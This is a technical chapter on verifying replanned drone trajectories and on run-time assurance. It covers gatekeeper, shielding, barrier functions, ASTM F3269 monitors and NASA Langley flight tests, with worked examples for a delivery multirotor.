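If the fallback needs a time $T_B$ to reach the backup set, the candidate is *valid* when

$$p_T(t) \in \mathcal{K}(t) \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T + T_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_T(T + T_B) \in \mathcal{C}(T + T_B).$$

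The multirotor takes 5 seconds to brake from 15 m/s, so its check covers $T + 5$ seconds. After that it is hovering in the backup set and can stay there indefinitely, so a check of a few seconds is enough to show that the candidate will remain safe.

Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, prove by induction that this safety carries over from one cycle to the next. Suppose the aircraft starts on a valid trajectory, such as a hover above its launch pad. If the next cycle finds a valid candidate, the aircraft switches to a trajectory that is safe for all later time. If it finds none, the aircraft stays on its current trajectory, which is already safe. Either way, the following cycle also starts from a safe trajectory, so the same argument applies to it.

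The planner can therefore time out or produce a nonsensical route without endangering the aircraft. The proof assumes that airspace mapped as safe is safe and stays safe, that the aircraft flies as simulated, and that the fallback leads to a state the aircraft can hold.

### How far ahead the multirotor can commit

In the simplest case the multirotor flies straight ahead and its fallback is to brake. If it follows the new plan for $T$ seconds at speed $v$ and then brakes at $a$, it needs a distance of $vT + v^2/2a$. With a known free distance $D$ and a margin $m$, the longest valid switching time is

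$$T = \frac{D - m - v^2/2a}{v}.$$

At 15 m/s the drone needs 37.5 m to brake. With 60 m of free space and no margin, $15T + 37.5$ must not exceed 60, so $T$ is at most 1.5 seconds. A 6 m margin cuts this to 1.1 seconds.

In clear air, each cycle reveals a little more free space, so $T$ stays at 1.1 seconds and the drone never brakes. When the crane appears 60 m ahead, the free space stops growing, and the replanner has 1.1 seconds to find a detour that passes the check. If it doesn't find one, the drone brakes and hovers 6 m from the crane, where the replanner can keep searching.

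| Ground speed | Braking distance | Longest $T$ with a 6 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s (3 m/s tailwind) | 54 m | 0 s |
| 15 m/s | 37.5 m | 1.1 s |
| 10 m/s | 16.7 m | 3.7 s |
| 5 m/s | 4.2 m | 10.0 s |

In the tailwind, $T$ is zero even in clear air, so the check would make the drone slow down before it met any obstacle.

The aircraft thus checks a 5.5 km detour for obstacles about a second at a time. This works for cranes and trees, which the sensors can detect only from nearby, but not for energy, airspace limits or the number of people below, because a detour can be fine for the next second and still cross a school playground 3 km later. The acceptance check has to use stored data to test these three factors along the whole new route before the aircraft turns onto it.

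### Testing one step ahead, or adjusting the command

*Model predictive shielding* is a related method that also relies on a fallback. It uses the same candidates as gatekeeper but tests only one value of $T$, the time until the next check. If the aircraft could follow the plan for that long and still complete its fallback, it continues. Otherwise, it starts the fallback at once.

Suppose the multirotor's fallback is to brake and land, and a canal lies between 38 m and 50 m ahead. Braking now would stop the drone at 37.5 m, just short of the water. If the next check is 0.1 seconds away, shielding tests whether the drone could wait until then to brake. It would stop at 39 m, over the water, so shielding makes it brake now. With the same 6 m margin, gatekeeper also tests braking after $T = 1.1$ seconds. The drone would then stop at 54 m, on the far bank, so gatekeeper lets it fly on.

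However, shielding keeps a fallback available at almost every moment, while gatekeeper guarantees only the one at the end of the committed trajectory. For most of a second, the gatekeeper drone could not brake and land without ending up in the canal, which matters if a fault forces it to land early.

A *backup control barrier function* adjusts the planner's command instead of accepting or refusing it. The software simulates the fallback from the present state and finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along it. It then picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

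$$\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a function that increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small.

For the multirotor approaching the crane, $h$ is the free distance minus the braking distance, or 22.5 m at first detection. If the designer sets $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, the drone may accelerate by at most

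$$u \le a\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

When $h$ is 22.5 m, this allows an acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s², so the drone can hold a constant speed. Once $h$ falls below 15 m, which happens 52.5 m from the crane, the limit becomes negative and the drone has to slow down. With gatekeeper, the drone would keep its speed until it was 43.5 m away and then brake fully.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. They proved that gatekeeper accepts the planner's command in every state where shielding does, provided gatekeeper's search includes the single value of $T$ that shielding uses. The same result does not fully hold for the barrier method, because gatekeeper may reject the command in states at the edge of the region where the barrier method leaves it unchanged.

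They also ran two simulations. In one, a robot had to cross a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car drove along a clear lane with a moving obstacle in the next lane, and the car's fallback was to change to an empty lane farther over.

| Average of five trials | Barrier function | Shielding | gatekeeper |
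|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time on the planner's command | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Hallway: computing time per check | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Road: time on the planner's command | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Road: computing time per check | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the barrier method and shielding kept sending the robot back to the pocket. On the road, both safety checks made the car leave a clear lane unnecessarily, which would be dangerous if the fallback lane were less safe than it looked.

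Testing the values of $T$ in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.3 ms without changing the robot's behaviour. Neither simulation involves an aircraft, and one of the reviewers, Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper. The scenarios also suit a method that can search beyond a temporary lack of fallbacks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding if its search is too short or tries too few values of $T$.

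### Simulations and flights with gatekeeper

In the original simulation, Agrawal and colleagues had an uncrewed aircraft trace the edge of a spreading wildfire. Its fallback was to fly directly away from the fire, faster than the fire's maximum rate of spread, because the fire could reach a hovering aircraft. In their simulations, gatekeeper ran about 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimization problem to find the next commands. They also flew a quadrotor that mapped an unknown space as it went, while gatekeeper filtered a human pilot's commands to prevent collisions.

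In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) simulated three aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones they had to avoid. The leader followed a path planned in advance, and the followers' fallback was to join that path. The team compared gatekeeper with an ordinary barrier filter, which has no fallback, and with a full trajectory optimizer.

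| Method | Total computing time | Entered a zone |
|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 3.61 s | No |
| Barrier filter | 9.49 s | Yes |
| Trajectory optimizer | 302.65 s | Yes |

The barrier filter also pushed the leader off a safe path because that path approached a zone faster than the filter allowed. The simulation did not check for collisions between the aircraft.

In the same work, Agrawal and Panagou show how to bound the performance the mission loses. The candidate matches the plan up to time $T$, so the total loss cannot exceed the loss from deviating after $T$. The aircraft can calculate this bound in flight. For the multirotor, a large bound would mean that it is spending much of its time on fallbacks.

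All of these gatekeeper studies come from one research group at the University of Michigan, which flew only small aircraft. For a larger aircraft, the closest precedent is the helicopter whose small module chose among several planners' routes. Choudhury and colleagues report that the module always kept an emergency manoeuvre ready. In more than six months of flight tests at up to 56 m/s, the helicopter avoided unmapped mountains and no-fly zones that appeared during the flight. A helicopter braking at the multirotor's 3 m/s² would need over 520 m to stop from that speed, and therefore sensors with a much longer range.

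### Adding an energy budget

A hovering multirotor is safe only until its battery runs out, so a hover is not a true backup set. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes eware, a version of gatekeeper that corrects this. Eware counts a state as safe only if some energy remains, and its backup set is the area around the charging station. Each candidate trajectory follows the mission for a time and then returns to the charger. The team flew eware on a 0.82 kg quadrotor that can hover for 15 minutes. A further version, meSch, schedules several drones that share one charger, and the team flew it with three.

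The multirotor can end its flight at either the base or the customer's landing area. When the crane report arrives, the drone has 6 units of energy and faces a 3 m/s headwind. The full detour needs 6.9 units, so no candidate that follows it to the customer is valid. But the drone can follow the detour for up to 2.08 km and still get home, so gatekeeper would accept the first part. The drone would fly out for almost 3 minutes, turn round and land at its base with an empty battery and the parcel still on board.

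That is much better than running out of energy 700 m short of the customer. But if the crane report was false, the drone gave up a route it could have completed. So if the old route still passes every test, the acceptance check should let the aircraft leave it only for one that can also reach the destination. The check should also require a landing reserve.

Cherenson and colleagues extend the idea to any resource, such as position accuracy, that the aircraft uses up and can renew in certain places. They simulated a small fixed-wing aircraft without satellite navigation, whose position error grew by 3% of the distance it flew and returned to zero at known landmarks. With the error limited to 9 m, it could fly up to 300 m between landmarks. The aircraft could not hover, so its backup set was a circle around a landmark.

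To find fallbacks quickly, the software built a network of paths backwards from each landmark through air known to be safe. From most places, it could look up the most efficient way back. The aircraft turned back several times to fix its position again, but it reached the goal within both its safety and budget limits. When the safety limit was cut to 5 m, the aircraft could not reach the goal. It flew out, turned back and flew out again indefinitely, without ever breaking a limit. An operator would need a rule to end such a flight.

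In the same simulation, the camera also had to keep at least eight visual features in view. That condition is easy to test but hard to write as the smooth formula that a barrier function requires. Rules about people on the ground are similar, so they may be easier to include in a check that simulates a trajectory and tests each point.

### When the check uses the planner's wrong map

If a hoist rope is missing from the planner's map, a check that uses the same map will accept a path through the rope, because the known safe set $\mathcal{K}$ wrongly includes the space the rope occupies.

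Several methods share the weakness of relying on perception or predictions that they do not verify. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the perception system correctly identifies a part of the safe set. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) assumes that sensors work perfectly within their range and leaves faulty sensors to later work. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) treats predicting the surroundings as a separate problem and solves only how to respond to the predictions.

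The 2024 version of gatekeeper allows for bounded errors in the aircraft's estimate of its own state. But the check can catch an obstacle missing from the planner's map only if it uses information the planner did not, such as a map built from a different kind of sensor. Suppose the planner's map misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the check's map misses one in 100. If the errors are independent, both maps miss the same obstacle once in 100,000 cases. But the second map adds almost nothing for thin ropes if they are invisible to both sensors.

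The fallback also helps when the map shows a crane that does not exist, because a drone that can always stop in time can fly on and look before it takes a detour. If the report places the crane 1 km ahead, the multirotor can continue on its old route until its own sensors cover the spot. In the headwind it has 1 unit of energy to spare, enough for about 800 m of extra flying if the crane turns out to be real. This works only if the sensors reliably detect the obstacle and no airspace limit or crowd makes the approach unsafe.

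### When the aircraft does not fly as simulated

The 6 m margin allows for the multirotor braking somewhat less hard than expected. If it flies on for 1.1 seconds before braking, it has 43.5 m left before the crane, so it must decelerate at 2.6 m/s² or more. At 2.5 m/s² it would need 1.5 m more than that to stop, and would hit the crane. If the simulation ignored the 3 m/s tailwind, the multirotor would overrun the free space by 13.8 m.

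The energy check can fail in the same way. In still air, the multirotor could follow the detour for 2 km and return home on its 6 units of energy. With a 3 m/s tailwind on the way out and the same wind against it on the way back, it would need 6.7 units and come down about 530 m short of its base. A wind forecast for the return leg is therefore as important as a measurement of the present wind.

Flight tests show small errors of this kind. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor with a reference speed of 1 m/s flew through a cluttered hallway and hovered when it reached a dead end. It stayed within all the original obstacle limits, but the barrier value briefly fell slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations. A faster aircraft would travel farther before its software corrected the same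 timing error.

#### Checking every path the aircraft might take

*Reachability analysis* replaces the single simulated path with a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in, given limits on wind, noise and control error. Over time this set forms a tube around the planned path. If the tube touches no obstacle, the aircraft is safe under any disturbance within those limits.

*Computation-Aware Adaptive Planning and Scheduling for Safe Unmanned Airborne Operations* (Yel, Lin and Bezzo, 2020) uses the tube to decide when to replan. Its software finds the earliest time the tube could touch an obstacle and schedules the next sensor check and replan before then. The drone can therefore wait longer between checks in open air than near obstacles. The software also slows the drone on sharply curved paths, where it would otherwise drift farther from its plan.

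The width of the tube depends on whether the autopilot is correcting errors. Suppose gusts can accelerate the multirotor sideways at 0.5 m/s² and the autopilot makes no correction. After $t$ seconds, the aircraft could be $0.25t^2$ metres off its line. Flying on for 1.1 seconds and then braking takes 6.1 seconds in total, so the error could reach 9.3 m, more than the 6 m margin. With position feedback, the tube can stay much narrower. Yel and colleagues consider both cases, but their baseline example is a drone flying at 1 m/s with a 10 m sensor range, and they assume that it detects every obstacle within that range.

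Calculating these tubes in full is slow, so some methods do most of the calculation before take-off. *FaSTrack* (2017), a guide from the open-source motion-planning library OMPL, describes one. Engineers calculate the largest possible distance between the aircraft and its planned path, and in flight the software enlarges every obstacle by that distance. The planner can then use a simple, fast model of the aircraft. *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) lets the distance depend on the trajectory, so that a gentle turn isn't given the large distance a violent one needs.

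A simulation that checks for collisions only at sampled moments can also miss one that happens between them. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) notes that tightening the constraints can guarantee safety between samples. In practice, this means requiring more clearance at each sample than the aircraft needs.

### When something moves onto the committed trajectory

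If no new candidate passes, gatekeeper keeps the old trajectory without rechecking it. This is sound if its assumptions hold, because a safe trajectory then stays safe. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the known safe region only grows, and they leave moving obstacles to future work. A crane that swings its jib into the multirotor's stopping point would break that assumption.

A practical design would therefore recheck the committed trajectory in every cycle. If the new map shows the jib in the way and the drone was due to fly on for 1.1 seconds before braking, it can brake immediately and stop 16.5 m sooner. If braking immediately is still too late, tactical avoidance has to take over.

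If the software knows how fast a danger can move, it can shrink the safe region over time, as with the spreading fire. For fast aircraft, this quickly becomes restrictive. Suppose another drone is just beyond the multirotor's 60 m sensor range and approaching at 15 m/s. The multirotor needs 5 seconds to stop, and in that time the gap between them could shrink by 112.5 m. To be able to stop before they met, the multirotor would have to fly at about 9 m/s or less. Even then, the other drone could keep coming and hit it, so a hover is a backup set only against stationary obstacles.

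Shared flight plans can let an aircraft check a new route against traffic it cannot see. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025), each aircraft broadcasts its committed trajectory. A candidate trajectory must keep a minimum distance from every other aircraft's trajectory, including the fallback at its end. Each aircraft plans in its own time slot, so two aircraft cannot move into the same gap at once. The method avoided all collisions in 100 randomized simulations of a city.

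The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that computing takes almost no time. With the 2-second radio round trip from the earlier small-drone system, two multirotors flying towards each other would get 60 m closer before either could get a reply. Designers would have to add that distance to the required separation or make each aircraft wait for confirmation before it commits to a new route. Detect and avoid is still needed for aircraft that don't broadcast.

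### When the fallback is unsafe

The proof assumes that the backup set is safe, so if the set is defined wrongly, the proof no longer guarantees the safety of any trajectory that ends in it. A hover 6 m from the crane may be clear of obstacles but directly above a playground. The MK30 that descended onto a cart and the Boeing CV2 that cut its motors in a crosswind were both damaged during contingency actions. The designer has to apply the same tests to the fallback as to the route, including checks for people below, wind and remaining energy.

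A fallback may also go unused for years. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) point out that an aircraft may never use its backup controller, which can serve only as proof that a safe option exists. This is good for the mission, but normal service then provides little evidence that the fallback works, so engineers have to fly it deliberately, at full speed and in the strongest permitted wind.

Several fallbacks help if they fail for different reasons. The multirotor could brake and hover, land in a nearby field or return to base, and the check could accept a candidate route that ends in any of these. If the field were closed, the aircraft could still hover or return to base. An empty battery would rule out all three, so each fallback needs its own energy calculation.

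### What a strict check costs

Rejecting a good route uses time and energy and may lead to an unnecessary fallback. Agrawal and colleagues warn that simple ways of adding safety margins can leave an aircraft stuck. For example, a multirotor that must stay 10 m from buildings can pass through a gap 22 m wide. If the designer adds 3 m on each side for position error, the aircraft needs 26 m and may hover in front of a gap it could have used.

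The earlier risk formula shows when a strict check is worthwhile. In the example used there, a replanner without a separate check left about 259 accidents per million flights. If a check catches 90% of the unsafe new routes and also refuses 10% of the good ones, accidents fall to about 71 per million flights, not counting any caused by fallbacks. If every refusal leads to a fallback, there are about 2,260 fallbacks per million flights. If 1% of those end in an accident, the total rises to about 94. The check stops reducing risk if more than about 8% of fallbacks end in an accident.

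Most of those fallbacks happen on flights whose old route was safe, so letting the aircraft stay on an old route that still passes the check would avoid many of them. The 90% figure is optimistic for unneeded replans, because the false map that caused the replan may also cause the check to pass an unsafe route. If the check caught only 30% of the unsafe routes produced by unneeded replans, the total before counting fallbacks would be about 191.

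Better fallbacks also reduce refusals. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* presents a method that adds regions during flight to the set in which a fallback may end. Its example is a simulated quadrotor descending through a narrow slot. Kim and colleagues found that a poor fallback shrinks the region from which an aircraft can recover with any of the three methods.

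#### Danger on the old route during the check

The checks in the hallway simulation took an average of about 11 ms at most, during which the multirotor would fly 16 cm. Agreeing on a new route with other traffic takes much longer. Even in the 8.8 seconds that a search typically took in NASA's helicopter test, the multirotor would fly 132 m at full speed, far past the crane.

If a map or radio message warns the drone of an obstacle several hundred metres in advance, it has time to finish a long check of the new route while still flying the old one. It has only 1.1 seconds if its own sensors first detect the obstacle at 60 m. Slowing to 5 m/s well before a suspected obstacle raises this to 10 seconds, just enough for a typical long check. But if the motors draw about the same power at 5 m/s as at the original speed, the drone uses three times as much energy per kilometre, so it can fly slowly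 only for short stretches.

When the time runs out, the drone should brake and continue the search from a hover. At cruising power, its 1 unit of spare energy lasts 67 seconds. After that, it can no longer reach the customer even if the old route is clear. The designer should therefore set a time limit for the hover and choose in advance where the drone goes when that limit is reached.

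## Monitoring the flight and falling back

An acceptance check tests a new route once, using the data available when the aircraft commits to it. Afterwards a motor can weaken, the satellite signal can fade, or the wind can push the aircraft towards a closed area. Run-time assurance covers the rest of the flight by using a trusted monitor to switch control to a trusted fallback when the aircraft nears a limit. But the fallback also changes the aircraft's path, usually immediately and without a route search, so it can replace a safe path with an unsafe one.

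### The parts of a run-time assurance system

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269-21, 2021) describes the design for uncrewed aircraft. Four trusted parts surround an untrusted part, which the standard calls the *complex function*. This can be any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, the documented process of requirements, reviews and tests that regulators normally expect. An off-the-shelf autopilot would count, as would a replanner that uses machine learning.

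| Part | What it does | Example in the delivery multirotor |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the other parts can trust | Compares the satellite position with the accelerometers |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and selects which function has control | Compares the distance to the crane with the distance needed to stop |
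| Switch | Passes exactly one set of commands to the aircraft | Connects the autopilot to the replanner or to the fallback |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Brakes and hovers |

The idea is much older than the standard. Researchers proposed it in 1998 as the *simplex architecture*, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the group that revised the standard. In this architecture, a simple, reliable controller protects a more capable one that nobody can fully verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a descendant, SOTER, a 2019 framework for programming robots with run-time assurance.

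A monitor that checks only how the aircraft is flying can stay simple because it doesn't have to evaluate routes, so it cannot reject a bad route until the effects appear in the flight. If it tracks only speed, height and distance from obstacles, it cannot distinguish the multirotor's detour over a school playground from an ordinary flight.

The monitor and the fallback also have to work in the same conditions. In the standard, the system's *coverage* is the range of conditions that have both a monitor and a fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a process in which the designer considers each condition the complex function is meant to operate in, and either provides a monitor and a fallback for that condition or forbids operation in it.

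A replan can take the aircraft somewhere it has no working fallback. Over the railway yard in the earlier example, the multirotor can detect a failing battery but has nowhere to land. The acceptance check should therefore treat any such stretch as a reason to reject the route.

### Setting the switching limit

ASTM separates two limits. Crossing the *predefined bound* counts as a failure of the whole system. The *trigger threshold* comes earlier, so that the fallback can finish before the aircraft reaches the bound. The standard's first edition, from 2017, lists what has to fit between them: the time to process sensor data, the time to decide, the time for the fallback to start, and the manoeuvre itself, plus a buffer if the risk assessment calls for one. For an aircraft that falls back by braking, the trigger distance is

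$$d = v\,(t_{\text{input}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{start}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m.$$

If the three delays add up to 0.5 seconds and the buffer $m$ is 6 m, the multirotor has to start its fallback 51 m from the crane. Its sensors detect the crane at 60 m, so the replanner has 9 m, or 0.6 seconds, to find a better option. In a 3 m/s tailwind the trigger distance is 69 m, which is beyond the sensors' range, so the system doesn't cover flying downwind at full speed. The standard allows the threshold to vary in flight, so a designer can tie it to ground speed.

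Returning to normal flight needs a rule too. Once the multirotor has stopped 6 m from the crane, the formula gives a trigger distance of 6 m, and a monitor that applied it literally could immediately hand control back to the replanner. The replanner might then accelerate towards the crane, trip the monitor and start the cycle again. Nagarajan and colleagues warn designers about this rapid switching, known as *chattering*. It is safer to return control only after a new trajectory has passed the acceptance check. The 2017 edition also suggests treating repeated fallbacks in one mission as a sign that the complex function is not working properly.

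### What independence requires

*Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, sets five conditions for run-time assurance. Designers must state clearly what property the monitor checks, show that it checks that property correctly, keep it independent of the system it watches, assure it by conventional means, and give it a higher assurance level than that system. The fallback needs the same care, and switching to it must not create a hazard, for example through an abrupt change of command.

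As Nagarajan and colleagues express it, the trusted parts need the same level the complex function would have needed by itself. If a fault in the replanner could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the strictest level.

A monitor on a separate computer is still not independent if it uses the same data as the system it checks. Suppose an attacker shifts the multirotor's satellite position by 8 m, as in the earlier spoofing example. Giving the monitor its own receiver protects it if the other receiver breaks, but both receivers pick up the same false signal. To detect the shift, the monitor needs a position source that fails for different reasons, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks.

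### NASA Langley's flight tests

NASA's Langley Research Center tested such a system on a 13.2 kg drone with eight motors. The complex function was a commercial autopilot running ArduPilot's multirotor software. Separate research computers ran the monitors, chose a response and could change the autopilot's flight mode. Ancel, Moore and colleagues report two series of flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the research computers were disconnected from the autopilot and only logged the responses they would have commanded. In 54 flights between July 2022 and October 2023, the autopilot carried out the commands.

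Moore, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance*, explain the monitors and their thresholds.

| Monitor | What sets it off | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Less than 50 feet (15.2 m) from a mapped building or tree | Hover |
| Battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight time left | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link | Control pulses shorter than 950 microseconds | Fly to an assigned site and land |
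| Satellite navigation | Failure levels of 6 satellites or 10 m of horizontal uncertainty | Land immediately |
| Safeguard (geofence) | After a total power loss, the drone would fall across a boundary | Land immediately |
| Loss of control | A combination of the chance of failure and the harm to people below | None, assigned site or immediate landing |

When several monitors raised alerts, the software chose a response by a fixed order of priority: landing immediately, then flying to an assigned site, then hovering. In logged flight 68, for example, it chose an immediate landing because of alerts from the battery and loss-of-control monitors, although a nearby building would otherwise have made it choose a hover.

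NASA developed Safeguard to a higher assurance level than the other functions and gave it its own GPS receiver. Safeguard continuously predicts where the drone would hit the ground if all power failed. This is a stricter test than checking whether the drone itself is inside the fence, and it needs its own buffer. At 60 m and 15 m/s, the delivery multirotor would land about 52 m ahead of its position. If it begins to brake at 3 m/s², the predicted impact point still moves forward 3.4 m over the next 1.5 seconds, because at first the drone advances faster than braking shortens the distance it would travel while falling. If braking starts half a second after the impact point reaches the boundary, the point ends up about 11 m past it.

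Before the research computers changed the flight mode, another monitor checked that the autopilot could execute the change. The monitor allowed an immediate landing from any state. A hover required healthy position and velocity data, and a flight to an assigned site also required valid landing coordinates. Resuming the planned route required valid waypoints and the pilot's permission.

#### Two flights in detail

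Flight 097 followed a triangular course past buildings and crowds. The drone came too close to a building twice, and each time the system ordered a hover. When the drone was then over a dense crowd, the system ordered it to fly to an assigned landing site. Another nearby building would have triggered a hover, but the flight to the landing site had higher priority. At the fourth test point, the system ordered an immediate landing. After each of the first three responses, the pilot disconnected the research computers, flew the drone past the hazard and reconnected them. After the fourth, the pilot left them disconnected for the rest of the flight.

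In flight 115 the research system responded six times. In a seventh event, the drone's telemetry link to the ground weakened as it approached a building, and the autopilot's own failsafe turned the drone towards a landing site before the research system had ordered anything. The same failsafe took over at least once in four of the nine active flights that Moore and colleagues describe. The design therefore had a gap, because the independent monitor did not control the autopilot's failsafe.

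The last response in flight 115 was to land immediately because the battery was low. The pilot made the drone hover instead, flew it back towards the launch point and landed there. The drone evidently had enough energy to reach a prepared site. The test range was about 0.6 km along each side, so the drone could cross it in under 90 seconds at the 7 m/s return speed on the team's checklist.

On a longer flight, an alert at the same 200-second threshold can come too late. The delivery multirotor in the earlier example has about 400 seconds of flight left when it starts its 5.5 km detour into the headwind. The alert would come 200 seconds later, 2.4 km along the detour and 320 m past the point of no return. With 200 seconds of flight left, the multirotor could reach neither the customer, 258 seconds away, nor the base, 244 seconds away. A battery monitor therefore has to compare the remaining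 flight time with the time needed to reach the nearest landing site.

The 50-foot (15 m) obstacle threshold also suits only slow flight. If checking and deciding take 1.5 seconds and the aircraft brakes at 3 m/s², a drone flying at the checklist's 5 m/s needs about 12 m to stop, and the delivery multirotor needs 60 m from full speed.

#### What the flights left untested

The buildings that the drone nearly hit and the crowds below it were virtual. The range had no people on it, and the obstacle monitor compared the drone's position with a stored map, so the flights do not show whether sensors would have detected a real wall or crowd. Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but not full validation.

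To avoid damaging the drone, the team also set the wind input to a constant 8 m/s, which made the software rate loss of control as at least "probable" (a likelihood of 10% or more). In practice, the response then depended on the number of virtual people below. The flights tested whether the software followed its table, but not whether it could recognize an aircraft about to fail.

The executability check never had to reject a command during the flights, because the software that issued the commands produced only valid ones. The team tested rejections in the laboratory. The check also covers only whether the autopilot can execute a command, so it permits an immediate landing at any time, including above a crowd.

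Moore and colleagues did not set out to evaluate what the autopilot did after each mode change, and pilots usually took over soon afterwards. Flight 102 was the only one of the nine active flights they describe in which the automated response continued to a full landing. In flight 098, for unexplained reasons, the drone hovered over its last waypoint without receiving the landing command that the team expected.

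The untrusted autopilot also had to carry out every fallback. If it sent no status signal for more than 10 seconds, the monitor would record a failure, but any order to land would still go to the same autopilot. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full system needs an independent, highly assured controller for this case.

### An order to land over a crowd

At the fourth test point of flight 097, the drone was in a narrow corridor between two virtual buildings, above a dense virtual crowd. The required response to the buildings was to hover, but the required response to the crowd was to land immediately, which took priority. When the pilot reconnected the research computers, the drone began to descend. The pilot took back control within seconds.

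The ranking explains why landing took priority over hovering, but the command to land came from the risk table. Under that table, the drone stays on its route when few people are below. When there are more, it diverts to an assigned landing site, as it had done half a minute earlier. Over the densest crowd, it lands on the spot. Because the table assigns more urgent responses to higher casualty estimates, the highest estimate brings the drone down among the people the response is meant to protect.

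There is an argument for landing at once. A controlled descent is better than a fall, and an aircraft about to lose control may not have time to go elsewhere. Whether that holds depends on how long each option takes. Let $\lambda$ be the constant rate at which the aircraft loses control, $N$ the expected number of people hurt if it falls on the crowd, and $L$ the smaller number hurt if it lands there under control. If descending takes $t_d$ and flying clear of the crowd takes $t_x$, the expected harm is

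$$H_{\text{land}} = N - (N - L)\,e^{-\lambda t_d}, \qquad H_{\text{leave}} = N - N e^{-\lambda t_x}.$$

Flying clear of the crowd is better than landing whenever the time to leave, $t_x$, is shorter than the time to descend, $t_d$, however high the failure rate. The landing speed in the checklist is 0.5 m/s, so the last 10 m of descent take 20 seconds. At 5 m/s, the drone would fly 100 m in that time. Unless the crowd was very large, the drone could probably have flown clear of it sooner than it could have landed.

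The formula somewhat overstates the danger of landing, since a fall from 2 m does less harm than one from 30 m. It also assumes that the drone has an empty place to go and a clear route there. A battery with 10 seconds left would rule out both options, and a drone that has lost its position estimate cannot safely fly along a corridor between buildings.

A better rule would need to account for who is below the path and at the landing spot for each option, how long the manoeuvre takes, how long the aircraft can keep flying, and whether it can still navigate. It should first discard any fallback that fails the tests for a new route, then choose the least harmful of the rest. It should also distinguish a drone flying towards a wall from one that is only near it, because hovering solves only the first problem.

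Before these results, Neogi and colleagues considered two simultaneous hazards and found no simple answer. One response may greatly reduce the risk from the first hazard but only slightly reduce the second, while another reduces both moderately. They warn that choosing the response with the largest total reduction can be a mistake if it mostly reduces a less serious risk and leaves a possible fatality in place.

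The flight to an assigned site can also be an unsafe replan. In Langley's tests, the drone climbed to a preset altitude, flew directly to the nearest prepared site and landed. The checklist sets that altitude at 30 m. If the delivery multirotor used the same procedure from its detour, the straight line could lead over the playground or into a crane taller than 30 m. Engineers can check such lines before take-off for an approved route, but a replan changes where the lines start, so the aircraft would have to check them again in flight.

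### Monitors written as requirements

NASA has tools that generate monitors from requirements. FRET turns requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic, and Copilot generates monitoring code from formal specifications. NASA has combined the two to produce monitors for ICAROUS, its software for autonomous drone flight. The team at Langley used Copilot for the check on flight modes.

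Under the earlier requirement, the multirotor must respond within 0.8 seconds of predicting danger. A generated monitor would start a timer at the prediction and clear it when the aircraft commits to a checked trajectory or starts its fallback. If the timer passes 0.8 seconds, the monitor reports a violation, but by then the multirotor has almost no time left to stop. Run-time assurance therefore also needs an earlier threshold to trigger the fallback. If starting the fallback takes 0.2 seconds, the monitor should act no later than 0.6 seconds after the prediction.

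*Stream monitoring* applies a similar approach to continuous data. Engineers write equations over incoming streams, such as position, speed and battery voltage, and the monitor recalculates them with each new value. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has used it on its uncrewed research aircraft.

A stream monitor could compare successive positions with the measured speed. At 15 m/s, the multirotor should move 3 m in 0.2 seconds, so a position that jumps 8 m further than that stands out. If an attacker spreads the same 8 m over a minute, the false movement is 0.13 m/s, which normal wind and sensor error can hide. A tighter limit on the mismatch would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms.

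#### Correcting the planner's commands

A *shield* sits between the planner and the autopilot and corrects unsafe commands. If the replanner sends the multirotor to a waypoint 40 m inside a closed area, a shield can substitute the nearest permitted point, so the aircraft can continue using the replanner instead of switching abruptly to a separate fallback. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* applies a related method, control barrier functions, to a full-sized aircraft, the VISTA F-16 jet.

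The shield must check the whole path to the corrected waypoint and confirm that the aircraft can still stop or leave from there. If the replanner has no record that the area has closed, it will keep requesting the same waypoint, and the multirotor will wait at the boundary until its battery runs low. The shield should therefore report each correction to the replanner and start the fallback after a set number of corrections.

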